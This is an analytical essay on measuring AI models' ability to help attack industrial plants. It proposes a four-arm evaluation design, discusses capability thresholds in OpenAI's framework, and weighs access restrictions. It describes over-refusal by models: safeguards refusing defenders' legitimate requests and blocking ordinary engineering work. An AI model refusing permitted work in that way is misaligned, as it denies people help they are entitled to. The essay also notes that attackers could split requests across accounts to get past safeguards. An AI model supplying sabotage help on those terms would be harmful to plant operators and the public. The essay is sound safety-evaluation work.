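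The scale usually runs from 0 to 10. A newcomer to security research could solve a challenge rated below 4, while one rated 9 or more needs top skills. If cᵢ is the score for capability i and n is the number of capabilities, the score for a step is

step score = ln(Σ e^cᵢ − (n − 1))

Because the formula uses exponentials, the hardest capability counts most toward a step's score. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall. The same formula combines the steps into a scenario score, and planning can add as many as two points. Irregular's example is a ten-step espionage operation based on the methods of APT29, a group widely linked to Russian intelligence. It scores 5.4, even though its hardest step scores 3.4.

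None of the six capabilities is process engineering, so SOLVE+ would need a seventh to cover an attack on a plant. Even then, the total wouldn't separate the two skills. If an attack has an intrusion step rated 3 and an engineering step rated 8, the formula gives

ln(e³ + e⁸ − 1) ≈ 8.0

before planning is added, and swapping the two ratings gives the same answer. Irregular calls the scenario score coarse by design and recommends reporting the scores for each step alongside it, which would show the difference. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) has a similar weakness, because it averages a score for finding software flaws with one for progress through an intrusion. It also publishes both parts, so readers can at least undo the averaging.

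Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests models on single tasks, on sequences of tasks, and on full campaigns with several possible routes. Each scenario has an attack tree, a diagram of the possible steps and what has to be true before each one. The benchmark also records why runs fail, for example because the model chose the wrong branch or lost track of earlier information. AISI's step counts don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, and *CyScenarioBench* could help distinguish the two. A model that passes every task separately but fails the sequence probably has the second problem. Irregular says its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

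*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) likewise distinguishes an isolated error from a weakness that persists across dependent actions. It treats a capability score and a diagnosis of difficulty as answers to different questions. But even a perfect diagnosis of a failed run can't show what the model would have done at the stages it never reached.

### Supplying the missing stage

An evaluator can separate the two skills by giving the model whatever it failed to get for itself. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for attacks on web applications. If an agent couldn't identify the flaw in an application, the researchers told it which flaw was there and let it try to exploit it. They also ran the agents with and without a knowledge base that included attack templates.

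The main reported finding is a large gap between exploiting flaws and identifying them. Agents exploited up to 90% of the flaws when they knew what to attack, but identified only about 50% on their own. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 90% comes from runs with the knowledge base and the 50% from runs without it. The table adds up the published results for five agents on the same 50 flaws.

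| | Identified the flaw | Exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge base | 134 of 250 (54%) | 142 of 250 (57%) |
| With the knowledge base | 217 of 250 (87%) | 188 of 250 (75%) |

Under equal conditions, the gap nearly disappears without the knowledge base and reverses with it. Supplying the missing stage is still a good idea, but the comparison has to change one thing at a time. *PentestEval* (2025) uses a simpler version of this idea, starting each stage of a test from an expert's correct answer to the previous stage.

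### One plant, four versions of the test

In a test of an industrial attack, the evaluator can give the model controller access, an expert's process plan, both, or neither. These four versions of the test are usually called arms. All four use the same model, goal and simulated plant, and the evaluator assigns runs to arms at random.

The plant should be fictional, with both a network and a realistic process. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. All four arms could use a similar simulation. A run could count as a success if the process stays outside its certified safe envelope for a set time.

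Suppose the success rates, which are invented, come out like this.

| | No process plan | Expert's process plan |
|---|---|---|
| No access supplied | 10% | 50% |
| Controller access supplied | 20% | 100% |

Supplying access doubles the success rate, from 10% to 20%. Supplying the plan multiplies it by five, from 10% to 50%. Process engineering is therefore the bottleneck for this model. If a is the chance that the model gets access by itself and e is the chance that it works out the engineering, the results fit

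P(success) = a × e = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Supplying access sets a to 1 and leaves 0.2, while supplying the plan sets e to 1 and leaves 0.5.

The conveyor-belt test can help decide what goes into each package. The access package would contain a working connection to the controllers and a program for reading and writing values, both of which would be just as useful on a conveyor belt. The plan would describe which physical condition to aim for, which equipment to adjust and how the process should respond, without any passwords or network addresses. A list that matches the controller's values to pumps and heaters would be useless on a belt, so it belongs with the plan. If the evaluator put that list in the access package, the model would look better at engineering than it is.

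PLCBench's experiments with a software PLC and with richer process readings come close to the four-arm design. But the richer readings don't give the model a plan, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test them on the two PLCs where access was hard. The four-arm design also avoids the selection bias that affects PLCBench's conversion rates, because every run in an arm gets the same help, regardless of how well it would have done without it.

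### Why one arm supplies everything

The arm with both kinds of help tests whether the task is feasible. A model that has a working connection and a correct plan should nearly always succeed. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, something other than the two skills is stopping it. The simulator may be faulty, the budget may be too small, the supplied plan may be wrong, or the model may be bad at following a plan.

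A script like the one Zhou and colleagues ran can confirm that the plant is able to reach the target, but not whether a model with a limited budget could follow written instructions. An evaluator should therefore use both a script and the fully assisted arm. If the script reaches the target and the fully assisted model doesn't, the plant probably isn't the cause of the failure.

The fully assisted arm also provides a correction. Suppose the four success rates were 3%, 6%, 15% and 30%. The evaluator can divide by the last one to estimate each skill:

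a = P(plan supplied) / P(both supplied) = 15 / 30 = 50%

e = P(access supplied) / P(both supplied) = 6 / 30 = 20%

The skill levels are the same as before, but the model now fails 70% of the time for some further reason. The evaluator should find that reason before drawing conclusions about either skill.

### When one skill helps the other

The simple product assumes that the plan helps only with the engineering and the access package only with the intrusion. In a real plant, the skills may interact. A plant might have ten controllers, only one of which runs the equipment that matters. Without knowledge of the process, a model may not be able to tell which one to target and may use its whole budget breaking into the wrong ones. The plan would then help with intrusion too.

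An evaluator can check for this with the ratio

R = P(neither) × P(both) / (P(access) × P(plan))

If the product rule holds, R is 1. The invented rates give 0.1 × 1 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 1. If the plan alone raised success to 80% instead of 50%, with the other rates unchanged, R would fall to about 0.63. The plan would then multiply success by eight when the model has to break in but only by five when it already has access, so part of the plan's value must come from making the break-in easier.

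R can also rise above 1. A model that breaks in by itself may find manuals and project files on the way, which a model given access would miss. If missing them lowered the success rate with access from 20% to 12%, R would be about 1.7.

Pooling different plants can produce the same pattern without any interaction. For example, a model might have a 90% chance at each skill at one plant and a 10% chance at each at another. The product rule holds exactly at both plants. But averaged over the two, success is 41% with no help, 50% with either kind of help alone and 100% with both, which makes R about 1.6. Evaluators should therefore calculate R for each plant before combining the results.

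The usual statistical method for experiments like this adds effects together, which can also mislead. *EO-Agents* (2026) swapped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among three roles in a system that generates research ideas, then used this method to measure how much each role and each pair of roles contributed to the variation in quality scores. Adding effects is reasonable for quality scores, but the success rates of an attack's stages multiply. In the first example, access adds 10 percentage points without the plan and 50 with it, so an evaluator who added effects would report a strong interaction where there isn't one. Comparing ratios, or the logarithms of the success rates, avoids this error.

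### How many runs are enough

With 40 runs in each arm, the invented rates would produce 4 successes with no help, 8 with access, 20 with the plan and 40 with both. The difference between 4 and 8 successes is not statistically significant, so it wouldn't establish that access doubled the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 24% with no help and 9% to 36% with access. If access made no difference and the two arms had 12 successes between them, a split at least this uneven would happen about 35% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

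An evaluator would need about 200 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% would take about 20 per arm.

Forty runs are enough to identify the bottleneck here. Access alone yields 8 successes and the plan alone yields 20, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. Access also has a clear effect among runs with the plan, raising successes from 20 to 40. The comparison of 4 with 8 successes gives the weakest evidence in the experiment.

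Detecting an interaction takes many more runs. With 40 runs per arm, the 95% interval for R in the first example would be roughly 0.3 to 3.2. Reliably detecting the case where the plan also helps with the break-in would take about 470 runs per arm. But in that example, the plan raises the share of runs that reach the right controller from 50% to 80%, and logs from about 40 runs per arm would usually be enough to show this. It is therefore best to use stage scores together with the four arms.

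Runs on real PLCs take a lot of time. Zhou and colleagues' 240 runs used 118 hours of PLC time, or about half an hour each. At that rate, testing one model with four arms of 40 runs would take about 79 hours, and four arms of 200 would occupy one PLC continuously for more than two weeks. A full attack through an office network would take longer. At $85 a run, roughly what 100 million tokens cost with Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller test (160 runs) would cost $13,600 and the larger (800 runs) $68,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but an academic group testing several models might not be able to.

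Evaluators can save money by running most of the experiment on simulated controllers, many at once, and using real ones for a smaller check. They can also learn from failed runs by recording partial progress as well as success or failure. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in its corporate range, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. For the physical process, evaluators could measure the time spent outside the safe envelope.

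Forty runs on one plant also provide little evidence about other plants. Five runs on each of eight plants would usually be more informative, though the evaluator would have to allow for differences between plants. Zhou and colleagues allowed for these differences by treating each pairing of a PLC and a process as a unit, which gave a 95% interval of 67% to 92% for GPT-5.5's overall success rate.

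The evaluator also has to choose a suitable difficulty. The Next Web reports that in Booz Allen's tests of software flaws, models scored near the maximum on a flaw the firm had inserted, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine one in a large software library. A test this easy or this hard can't rank the models. A small pilot would show whether the plant is too easy or too hard before the evaluator pays for hundreds of runs.

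### What to keep the same

All four arms need the same general tools. CritBench's specialized software nearly doubled the models' average score on live devices, so an access package that also included better software would give the model two kinds of help at once. The evaluator could provide the software in every arm, so that the access package adds only the connection and permissions.

The token budget is harder to equalise. A model that is given access to the controller has more tokens left to work on the physical process, so its score can rise without any change in its engineering skill. The evaluator could set a separate budget for the work after the model reaches the controller. A real attacker probably wouldn't divide the budget this way, so the evaluator could also run some tests with one budget for the whole attack.

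Refusals can distort the results because a prompt that contains an attack plan looks more suspicious than one that doesn't. If the model refused half of all runs that included the plan, success with the plan would fall from 50% to 25%, and success with both kinds of help would fall from 100% to 50%. The estimate of engineering skill would then be 20% divided by 50%, or 40%, which is twice the true figure.

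A refusal in one setting also doesn't reliably predict a refusal in another. The Next Web describes a model that declined a task because it had no credentials, while a version of the same model tuned for cyber work carried out the same task. Developers can largely avoid this problem by testing a version without the usual safeguards. Outside evaluators may not have such a version, and if they don't, they should report refusals separately for each arm.

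The plant must also start every run in the same condition. Zhou and colleagues restored the PLC and the process before each run and checked that the reset had worked, because one agent's changes could otherwise help or hinder the next. They repeated runs that failed because of faulty equipment but counted refusals as failures. An evaluator should set such rules in advance, because deciding afterwards which failures to repeat could easily raise a score by accident.

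### Adding people to measure uplift

In the tests so far, the model has worked alone. To measure uplift, or how much the model helps people, an evaluator would give one group of participants controller access and have them work out the engineering, and give another group the process plan and have them try to break in. Within each group, the evaluator would randomly choose who could use the model.

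Suppose the model raises the success rate from 10% to 50% among the people with the plan, and from 10% to 20% among those with access. Its uplift is then 40 percentage points for intrusion and 10 for process engineering. About 20 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the larger effect, but detecting the smaller one would take about 200 per group. Few organisations could recruit that many suitable people, so a study like this could easily miss a modest uplift.

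Someone who has already attacked a plant knows how it works, so each participant should attempt a given plant only once. The evaluator should record each participant's experience with networks and industrial processes and balance it across the groups. Participants without the model should have a search engine and ordinary reference books, since a real attacker would have them.

Irregular suggests that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability, because a SOLVE+ score estimates how hard the step is for a person. This is a reasonable first estimate of uplift, and it costs far less than recruiting people. But a beginner may not know what to ask for, and may miss the kind of false lead that Forescout's researchers noticed. The estimate can also miss uplift, because a model that fails alone might succeed with a little help from someone who knows the plant.

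CyScenarioBench is meant to distinguish models that speed up capable attackers from those that let beginners do something new, but Irregular's description of the benchmark gives no results. The design with human participants could test this distinction directly by comparing how much the model helps beginners and experts, and by recording how long successful attempts took.

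## Which skill should trigger a destructive-capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For attacks that destroy industrial equipment, the threshold could depend on a model's intrusion skill, its process-engineering skill, or a combination of the two. Existing rules depend mostly on intrusion or the size of the harm, and very little on physical processes.

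### What the current rules measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cybersecurity levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

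Neither level requires knowledge of a physical process. Industrial systems come up only in OpenAI's explanation of why Critical matters, as one thing a lone attacker might hack. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) comes closer to requiring such knowledge, because its description of High includes meaningful help with "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects". That covers a physical result, but the skill is still intrusion.

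OpenAI treats biology differently in the same framework. A model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering work by itself. These levels specify who receives the help and include the practical work. An industrial equivalent would be a model that enables a competent hacker to wreck a plant they don't understand.

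The wording may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August. In November, OpenAI gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research. A Russian news report, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, still explained the rating in the old terms, so the new wording had apparently not taken effect.

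California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of several listed ways, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that coached a person through wrecking a refinery would probably fall outside that clause, even if the damage exceeded the threshold.

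The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists large-scale cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure, among the risks developers should assess. The code covers lowering the barriers for attackers, which could include engineering help, but its examples are tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. California and the EU leave developers to set their own capability thresholds.

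The amount of harm that counts also varies. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its dollar figure is at least a hundred times California's threshold for property damage. The damage to the refrigeration system in Israel fell far below both thresholds. An attack on one large refinery might reach California's, but an attacker would probably have to damage many plants or release something very toxic to reach OpenAI's. A developer could therefore reasonably decide that its framework doesn't cover engineered destruction at a single ordinary plant, which would leave most of the attacks discussed so far to other rules.

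### How GPT-6 Astra reached Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which described only evidence about software.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of these flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. Astra did much better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

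OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, where they supervised for safety but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. Astra gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

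Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the hardest group and had no success against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the targets were different and OpenAI gave Astra the source code and let it use up to 64 subagents. But the rule requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has described only two such successes in its own expert tests. OpenAI could have read the rule strictly and waited for more evidence. It chose the cautious reading, which seems right given how quickly the scores were rising.

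Process engineering played no visible part in the decision. None of the cyber tests in the system card involves industrial control or a physical process. The closest is SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test whose programs include firmware, but analysing firmware would be the same task whatever the device controlled.

OpenAI includes the disruption of industrial control systems among its three catastrophic cyber scenarios. For each scenario, it assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort needed to discover vulnerabilities, develop exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. These are all intrusion tasks. An attacker who completed them would, like the intruder at the heated tank, control the PLC without knowing what to do with it.

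A model can be rated Critical without any test of process engineering, because finding and exploiting zero-days is enough for the rating. OpenAI described Astra mainly in terms of that ability, and Astra would have been rated Critical even with no skill in process engineering.

OpenAI could model a test of process knowledge on the biology tests in the same document. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up 52 laboratory protocols that they had personally used, introduced realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The model has to identify and correct the mistakes. Astra scored 48%, above the 80th-percentile score of 36% among experts with PhDs. OpenAI also reports a score of 63% that counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound for any model that refuses some of the questions. Maintenance engineers could write similar questions about how a procedure went wrong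 and what it did to a machine.

OpenAI has since gone a little further into industrial systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Dragos put a model on a mock power plant network and told it almost nothing. The model separated the OT from the IT and found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for protective relays. These flaws exposed the relays' settings and breaker-tripping logic. Finding the flaws was intrusion, but an attacker would need this kind of site information for the engineering. The article doesn't report that the model interpreted the settings or worked out what would happen if they changed.

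### The case for an intrusion threshold

The argument for basing the threshold on intrusion has three premises. Anyone attacking a plant from a distance has to reach its controllers through a network. A model that can't help with that step can't make a remote attack more likely. Evaluators can measure intrusion better than any other part of an industrial attack.

Network intrusion skill can currently be measured better than process-engineering skill. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in one of its cyber test suites, so it can express a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. No test of process engineering has a comparable scale. However, in May, Mythos Preview solved all six of the cyber suite's longest tasks on every attempt, so the suite can't show how much better a newer model is.

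The case for requiring hacking skill is weak because attackers may not need a model's help to break in. The attackers who reached American controllers with the manufacturer's own software needed no exploit. Others might buy stolen passwords or already work at the plant. A model that was good at engineering but poor at hacking could explain to any of these people what to do next, yet it would stay below the threshold.

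Supporters of an intrusion threshold can reply that a model skilled at engineering but not at intrusion is unlikely. The same general abilities help with both skills, and GPT-5.5 ranked first on both in PLCBench. As long as the two rise together, an intrusion test also warns of engineering skill. This argument is reasonable for today's general-purpose models, but it would fail for a small model fine-tuned on plant engineering, or for a model whose developer had removed its hacking skill to stay below the threshold.

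The warning also has to lead to safeguards that cover engineering. Astra's cyber safeguards are meant to stop exploit development and intrusion, and a question about how a compressor fails doesn't look like either. A developer can sensibly use intrusion as the trigger, but must decide separately what the safeguards should restrict.

### The case for a process-engineering threshold

Others would base the threshold for destructive capability on lasting physical harm, and attackers usually need process knowledge to turn an outage into such harm. This knowledge also appears scarce among attackers, so a model that supplied it would add more to their capabilities than one that supplied another way into a network.

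An outage can be worse than lasting damage to equipment. A long winter outage at the Polish heating plant could have killed people, while a broken compressor mainly costs money. Operators can usually end an outage by restarting the equipment, so the longest outages tend to be those in which something has broken. This is probably true of large transformers, which are hard to replace, but it matters less for heating in winter, when even a short outage is dangerous.

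The bigger practical problem is that models would cross the threshold immediately. Much process knowledge is in textbooks, and Claude Opus 5.5 could already diagnose most faults in a simulated chemical plant. A threshold at that level would apply to every good model, including any that couldn't hack at all. Supporters could set it much higher, for example at finding a harmful state that a plant's designers had overlooked and holding the plant there despite its protections. That would be sensible, but nobody has a validated test for it.

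Process engineering probably isn't ready for a threshold under OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI formally tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available before frontier AI, and either immediate or irreversible in its effects. Process engineering fails at least the requirement to be measurable. But OpenAI's framework also has research categories, such as nuclear and radiological threats, for risks it studies before setting thresholds. Process engineering for sabotage would fit well there.

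### The case for a whole-chain threshold

A third proposal is to trigger safeguards only when a model can carry out a complete attack. Neither skill is enough by itself to destroy a plant, so testing them separately could trigger safeguards for a model that has only textbook engineering knowledge or only hacking ability. Testing for a complete attack also shows whether the model can sustain a long plan. OpenAI's end-to-end condition for Critical has this form, although it doesn't require a physical effect.

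A model that passed such a test on a realistic plant should certainly trigger a threshold. But a model that fails could still be dangerous, because the test only measures what the model can do alone. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, makes a similar objection to the High level. OpenAI's definition refers to "automating" cyber operations, but a model might greatly boost human attackers before it could automate anything.

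Evaluators can and should answer the objection by pairing the model with a person or by supplying the stage that it can't do. The result then estimates what the model adds for someone who already has one of the skills, rather than what the model can do alone.

### The case for whichever skill the attacker lacks

The remaining proposal makes that added help the basis of the threshold. Attackers have different skills before they open a chatbot, and a model increases the danger mostly by supplying the skill they don't have. Let Pᵢ be the chance that attacker i succeeds without the model, and Pᵢ′ the chance with it. A developer would require stronger safeguards if

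max (Pᵢ′ − Pᵢ) ≥ τ

where the maximum covers every type of attacker considered and τ is the largest acceptable increase.

OpenAI already does something like this for biology. According to the system card, it considers how the bottlenecks differ for lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was also working with other developers to understand the bottlenecks for different cyber attackers. Applying the method to industrial attacks would mean adding process engineering as a possible bottleneck.

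A developer can't know who will use its model, and a public release reaches every type of attacker at once. Almost any competent model will help one of them with something, so a threshold triggered by any help at all could restrict every such model. The formula therefore counts only large increases over what people could manage anyway. If a criminal group could hire a refrigeration engineer, or get the same advice from a model that is already public, a new model adds little.

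These increases are hard to measure. A study with human participants could need hundreds of people, few of whom would be real criminals. The four-arm design gives a cheaper approximation, in which a model that starts with controller access stands in for one helping a group that can already break in. Because the test doesn't subtract what the group could have done without the model, it would tend to overstate the increase, which is better for a safety threshold than understating it.

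### Three attackers and two models

An example with invented numbers shows how the proposals differ. A criminal group skilled in networks has an 80% chance of reaching a plant's controllers and a 5% chance of working out the engineering. A plant engineer with a grievance, attacking from outside, has a 5% chance of getting in and an 80% chance of working out the engineering. A state service has an 80% chance at both.

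There are also two models. Model X has the engineer's skills, and Model Y has the criminal group's. When an attacker uses a model, whichever of the attacker and the model is better at each part of the attack does that part. The attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each part.

| Attacker | Without a model | With Model X (good at engineering) | With Model Y (good at intrusion) |
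|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 4% | 64% | 4% |
| Plant engineer | 4% | 4% | 64% |
| State service | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Each model working alone succeeds 4% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A whole-chain threshold of 20% would miss both, even though each makes one type of attacker 16 times as likely to succeed. An intrusion threshold of 50% would catch Model Y and miss Model X, and a process-engineering threshold of 50% would do the opposite. A 20-percentage-point limit on the increase in an attacker's chance of success would catch both.

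A simpler rule, under which either skill alone triggers the threshold, would also flag both models. The two rules give different results when the missing skill is easy to find elsewhere. Suppose the criminal group could hire someone who raised its chance of succeeding at the engineering to 70%. It would then succeed 56% of the time without a model and 64% with Model X. That 8-point increase is below the limit, but Model X would still trigger the simpler rule because its engineering score hasn't changed.

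The table assumes that the attacker can use whatever the model supplies, but a criminal who knows nothing about compressors may not notice a bad instruction. If the group carried out Model X's engineering correctly only half the time, its overall chance of success would be 32%, still eight times what it was before.

Real attackers also don't match these three exactly. Many criminal groups would have no use for the ability to destroy a plant, but some might want to threaten to destroy one, since a believable threat to the machinery could bring a larger ransom.

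An engineer who still works at the plant may not need a model. In Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000, a former contractor used radio equipment and his knowledge of the sewage control system to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. A model good at intrusion is more useful to an engineer who has lost access or wants to attack an unfamiliar company. Promptly revoking passwords and recovering equipment when people leave would probably protect a plant from its own engineers better than any threshold for AI models.

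The table shows no gain for the state service, but a model might save it a great deal of time. If its specialists need six months to study one plant and a model cuts this to two, they could prepare six attacks a year instead of two. At a 64% success rate, the expected number of successes would rise from about 1.3 to 3.8 a year, even though the chance of success at each plant stayed the same. A threshold based only on that chance would miss this increase. OpenAI's definition of High, which refers to bottlenecks in scaling cyber operations, would fit the case better if evaluators counted the months of engineering as one of the bottlenecks.

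Of the four proposals, the best basis for a threshold is how much a model helps each type of attacker, because it's the only one that would flag both models. Nobody can measure this well yet. Until someone can, an intrusion threshold is a reasonable first trigger for general-purpose models, as long as crossing it also leads the developer to test how much the model helps people who already have access to the target.

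### What restricting engineering help would cost

A threshold matters because of the restrictions that follow it, and engineering knowledge is unusually hard to restrict without hurting the people who run plants safely. A saboteur would want to know what happens if a valve stays open, but a safety engineer asks the same question hundreds of times in a hazard study, so the wording doesn't reveal the purpose.

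Security professionals have already met this problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models have been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear directly related to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the affected work includes long-running agent tasks. An engineer could easily set such a task, such as having a model go through a month of plant data.

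Even an accurate filter would mostly stop innocent people. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrongly refused about 2.2% of harmless biology requests. Suppose an engineering filter had the same error rate, and that 10 in every million engineering conversations came from would-be saboteurs, which is a guess. If the filter caught all 10, it would also stop about 22,000 legitimate conversations, or 2,200 for each saboteur. The error rate on everyday questions could well be lower, because developers often choose difficult examples for such tests, but attackers are so rare that the filter would still stop far more legitimate conversations than malicious ones.

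Some of those 22,000 refusals could matter for safety. An operator trying to understand a fault may have only minutes, and a refusal could contribute to the kind of damage the restriction was meant to prevent. Plants have manuals and experienced staff and shouldn't depend on a chatbot in an emergency, but industrial companies evidently find the models useful. According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky believes these companies are feeding their OT problems into public models. Kaspersky considers this dangerous because it expects attackers to eventually benefit from the accumulated knowledge, but the practice also suggests that a broad restriction would affect many ordinary users.

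Restricting intrusion help also harms legitimate users, because defenders need to test their own systems. But far fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for a working exploit than to ask how a pump fails, and a developer can check many of them individually.

### Different access for different skills

Developers can already vary access by subject. OpenAI runs separate programmes for security researchers and for life-science organisations, each with its own eligibility rules and safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two further levels of cybersecurity access for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

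These levels greatly affect what a model will do. With Daybreak Blue, Astra's completion rate for requests to demonstrate an exploit rose from 2.4% to 92%, according to the system card. Astra still completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate set of advanced cyber tasks. A developer can evidently allow approved users to do one kind of work while still blocking most of another.

The same approach could leave general engineering knowledge open to everyone and restrict a few narrow tasks, such as planning how to defeat the protective systems of an identified plant, or combining an intrusion with advice on how to damage the equipment behind it. OpenAI's monitoring in chemistry is already about this specific. It restricts help with scaling up certain dangerous processes without restricting chemistry as a whole.

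A developer can also set limits by target. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI limits requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure and essential services. This avoids classifying every request as intrusion or engineering. But the people who ask most often about a water plant's weaknesses are probably those who run it, so OpenAI would need a way to recognise them. Its promise of $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for critical-infrastructure operators, local governments and other defenders gives it a reason to find one.

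Approval works badly against one of the three attackers, the engineer with a grievance. He works at a real plant and has a good reason to ask about its safety margins, so he would pass any identity check. OpenAI acknowledges that trusted users may go beyond their approved purpose or lose control of their accounts.

Approving users for each skill separately would limit the harm, because no one would get help with the skill they lack. A plant engineer could get more detailed engineering help but no exploits, while a security tester could get exploits but no advice on wrecking a compressor. Work that requires both skills, such as testing a refinery's defences, would need two people, one approved for each. NIST already recommends this kind of teamwork for judging the physical effects of an attack, so the arrangement shouldn't be too unfamiliar to the industry.

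Determined attackers could still get around it by asking for engineering help in one account and intrusion help in another. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. Its monitoring might link accounts on its own services, but the company can't see what the same person asks another company's model or runs on their own computer. A developer that sets a threshold for one skill should therefore assume that an attacker can get at least some help with the other elsewhere.
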